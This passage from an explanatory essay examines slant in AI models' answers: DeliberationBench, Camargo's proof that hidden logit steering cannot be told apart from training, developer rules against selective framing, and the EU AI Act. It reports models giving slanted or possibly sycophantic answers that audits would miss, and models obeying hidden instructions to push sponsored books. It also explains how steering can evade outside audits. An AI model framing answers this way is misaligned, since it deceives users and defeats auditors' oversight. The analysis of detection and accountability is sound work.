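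These results are preliminary, and the average effect is small. The researchers measured the slant in the answers, not whether anyone noticed it or voted differently. But users would find this slant hard to notice, because each gets an answer that leans towards what they already think. An auditor with a new account would miss it too, as would one who averaged the answers given to Democrats and Republicans, since the two shifts would largely cancel out.

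### Which influence is objectionable

An audit can show that an assistant favors one side, or that it changes people's minds, without showing that it has done anything wrong. Someone may have good reason to change her mind when an assistant explains a complicated tax proposal. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging a model's influence by comparing it with that of a process many people would accept as fair.

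Their standard is the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about a policy might still agree that this is a legitimate way to change one's mind about it.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They assigned 4,088 people to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with their assigned model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

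Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations with the models. This relationship was statistically significant for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01), but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. That is a high rate of people noticing a change in their own views, perhaps because they had set out to explore an issue and were asked about the conversation rather than any slant in it.

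In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but it did not change reliably after the conversations with the models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference may be that models are more sycophantic than political opponents, but they did not test this.

As a test for framing, the benchmark can err in both directions. If deliberation tends to raise support for nuclear power, an assistant that hides its drawbacks will move people the same way and score well. An assistant that reports new evidence against a proposal could move people the other way and score badly. Hewitt and colleagues recognise the second problem and recommend investigating large differences one by one, particularly those that benefit the company behind the model. They also note that experts have to choose what goes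 into the briefing materials, so the benchmark depends on their selection of facts. Nobody holds deliberative polls on products such as water filters or e-books, so the method can't assess most commercial advice.

### Where a slant comes from

Finding a slant doesn't reveal what caused it. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, calls this the inference attribution problem. An outsider normally sees only the finished text, which depends on the model's original training, later fine-tuning, hidden instructions, documents the system retrieves, and software that can alter the model's internal activity or word choices as it writes.

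Camargo proves that such steering can exactly imitate a differently trained model. Suppose a model is equally likely to open its summary with the drug's benefit or with the dropouts. Software could multiply the first probability by 1.1 and the second by 0.9 before the model picks an opening, which gives 55% and 45%. Another company could train a model that produces the same probabilities without steering. An auditor who collected a million answers from each system still couldn't tell which one had been steered.

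The general proof works the same way. Let P(w) be the probability that the original model gives a word w, and Q(w) the probability that the steering company wants. Multiplying each P(w) by Q(w)/P(w) produces Q(w). In practice, the software adds the logarithm of that ratio to the model's raw score for the word. This works for any target, as long as the original model gives some probability to every word the target requires.

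The argument is about what is technically possible. Camargo does not claim that any major provider secretly steers its assistant like this, and notes that real systems may leave other clues, such as leaked instructions or differences in response time. The source of a slant still matters because it determines who can fix it. Retraining a model won't help if a shop's hidden instructions caused the slant, as they did in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books. The source can also change while the model's name stays the same, so an audit from March may not describe the product in June.

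An auditor can sometimes trace a slant to its source by switching one component off. Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project could attribute part of the slant to ChatGPT's memory because users can disable that feature. Anthropic reports its even-handedness scores with and without the system prompt, which separates the prompt's effect from the model's. Outsiders usually can't switch off training or steering software.

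Camargo proposes that providers run their systems on hardware that can certify which model, instructions and steering rules were active. Providers would also keep a tamper-evident log of changes and let authorised auditors review them. The certificate would show that the declared system produced the answer, but people would still have to judge whether the declared rules were fair.

### What the developers' own rules say

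Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules against the kind of framing that audits look for. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its general-access Claude models, says that Claude should basically never deceive people, including by creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It also treats any influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Anthropic cites the constitution for the principle that Claude should give different political viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor".

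OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) states that under the company's rules, the Model Spec, ChatGPT should not manipulate users or "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them in a particular direction". The 2025 version of the Model Spec listed selective emphasis as one way a model might steer someone in pursuit of its own agenda.

An assistant that deliberately left out the placebo dropouts to make the drug look better would break both companies' rules. The rules are less helpful when the omission is unintentional. Every summary leaves out relevant facts, and the rules don't specify which omissions would mislead a patient deciding whether to take the drug.

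Published rules also don't guarantee how a model behaves. Anthropic says its system prompt is not foolproof, and that businesses building products on Claude don't have to follow its standards of political even-handedness. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, models from both companies followed hidden instructions to push sponsored books.

### The EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices in any AI system, including a general-purpose assistant. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, both to companies that supply such a system and to those that use it. It applies only when the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must also materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have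 made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

Most framing will fall outside this ban. A reader whom a chatbot deceives into buying a sponsored e-book has hardly suffered significant harm. A drug company that had an assistant hide a dangerous side effect would be much closer to violating the ban. An unintended latent slant would be difficult to classify as a purposefully manipulative technique, and because of the attribution problem, a regulator who sees only the answers may not be able to tell whether anyone intended a slant. Camargo adds that a slight shift may do no measurable harm to any one person but have a large total effect across millions of users, which a rule about significant harm does not easily cover.

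Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, mentions automation bias by name. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override or stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The awareness requirement applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions.

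A consumer who asks an ordinary assistant to summarise a drug trial would not usually have this protection, but an employer who used the same underlying model to rank job applicants would be using a high-risk system.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the date that applies to each type of system.

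Awareness of automation bias may do little without the other duties. Kupfer and colleagues' warning did not improve hiring choices, and Skitka's training did not reduce omission errors. An overseer who knows about automation bias still needs access to the facts the system left out and enough time to review them.
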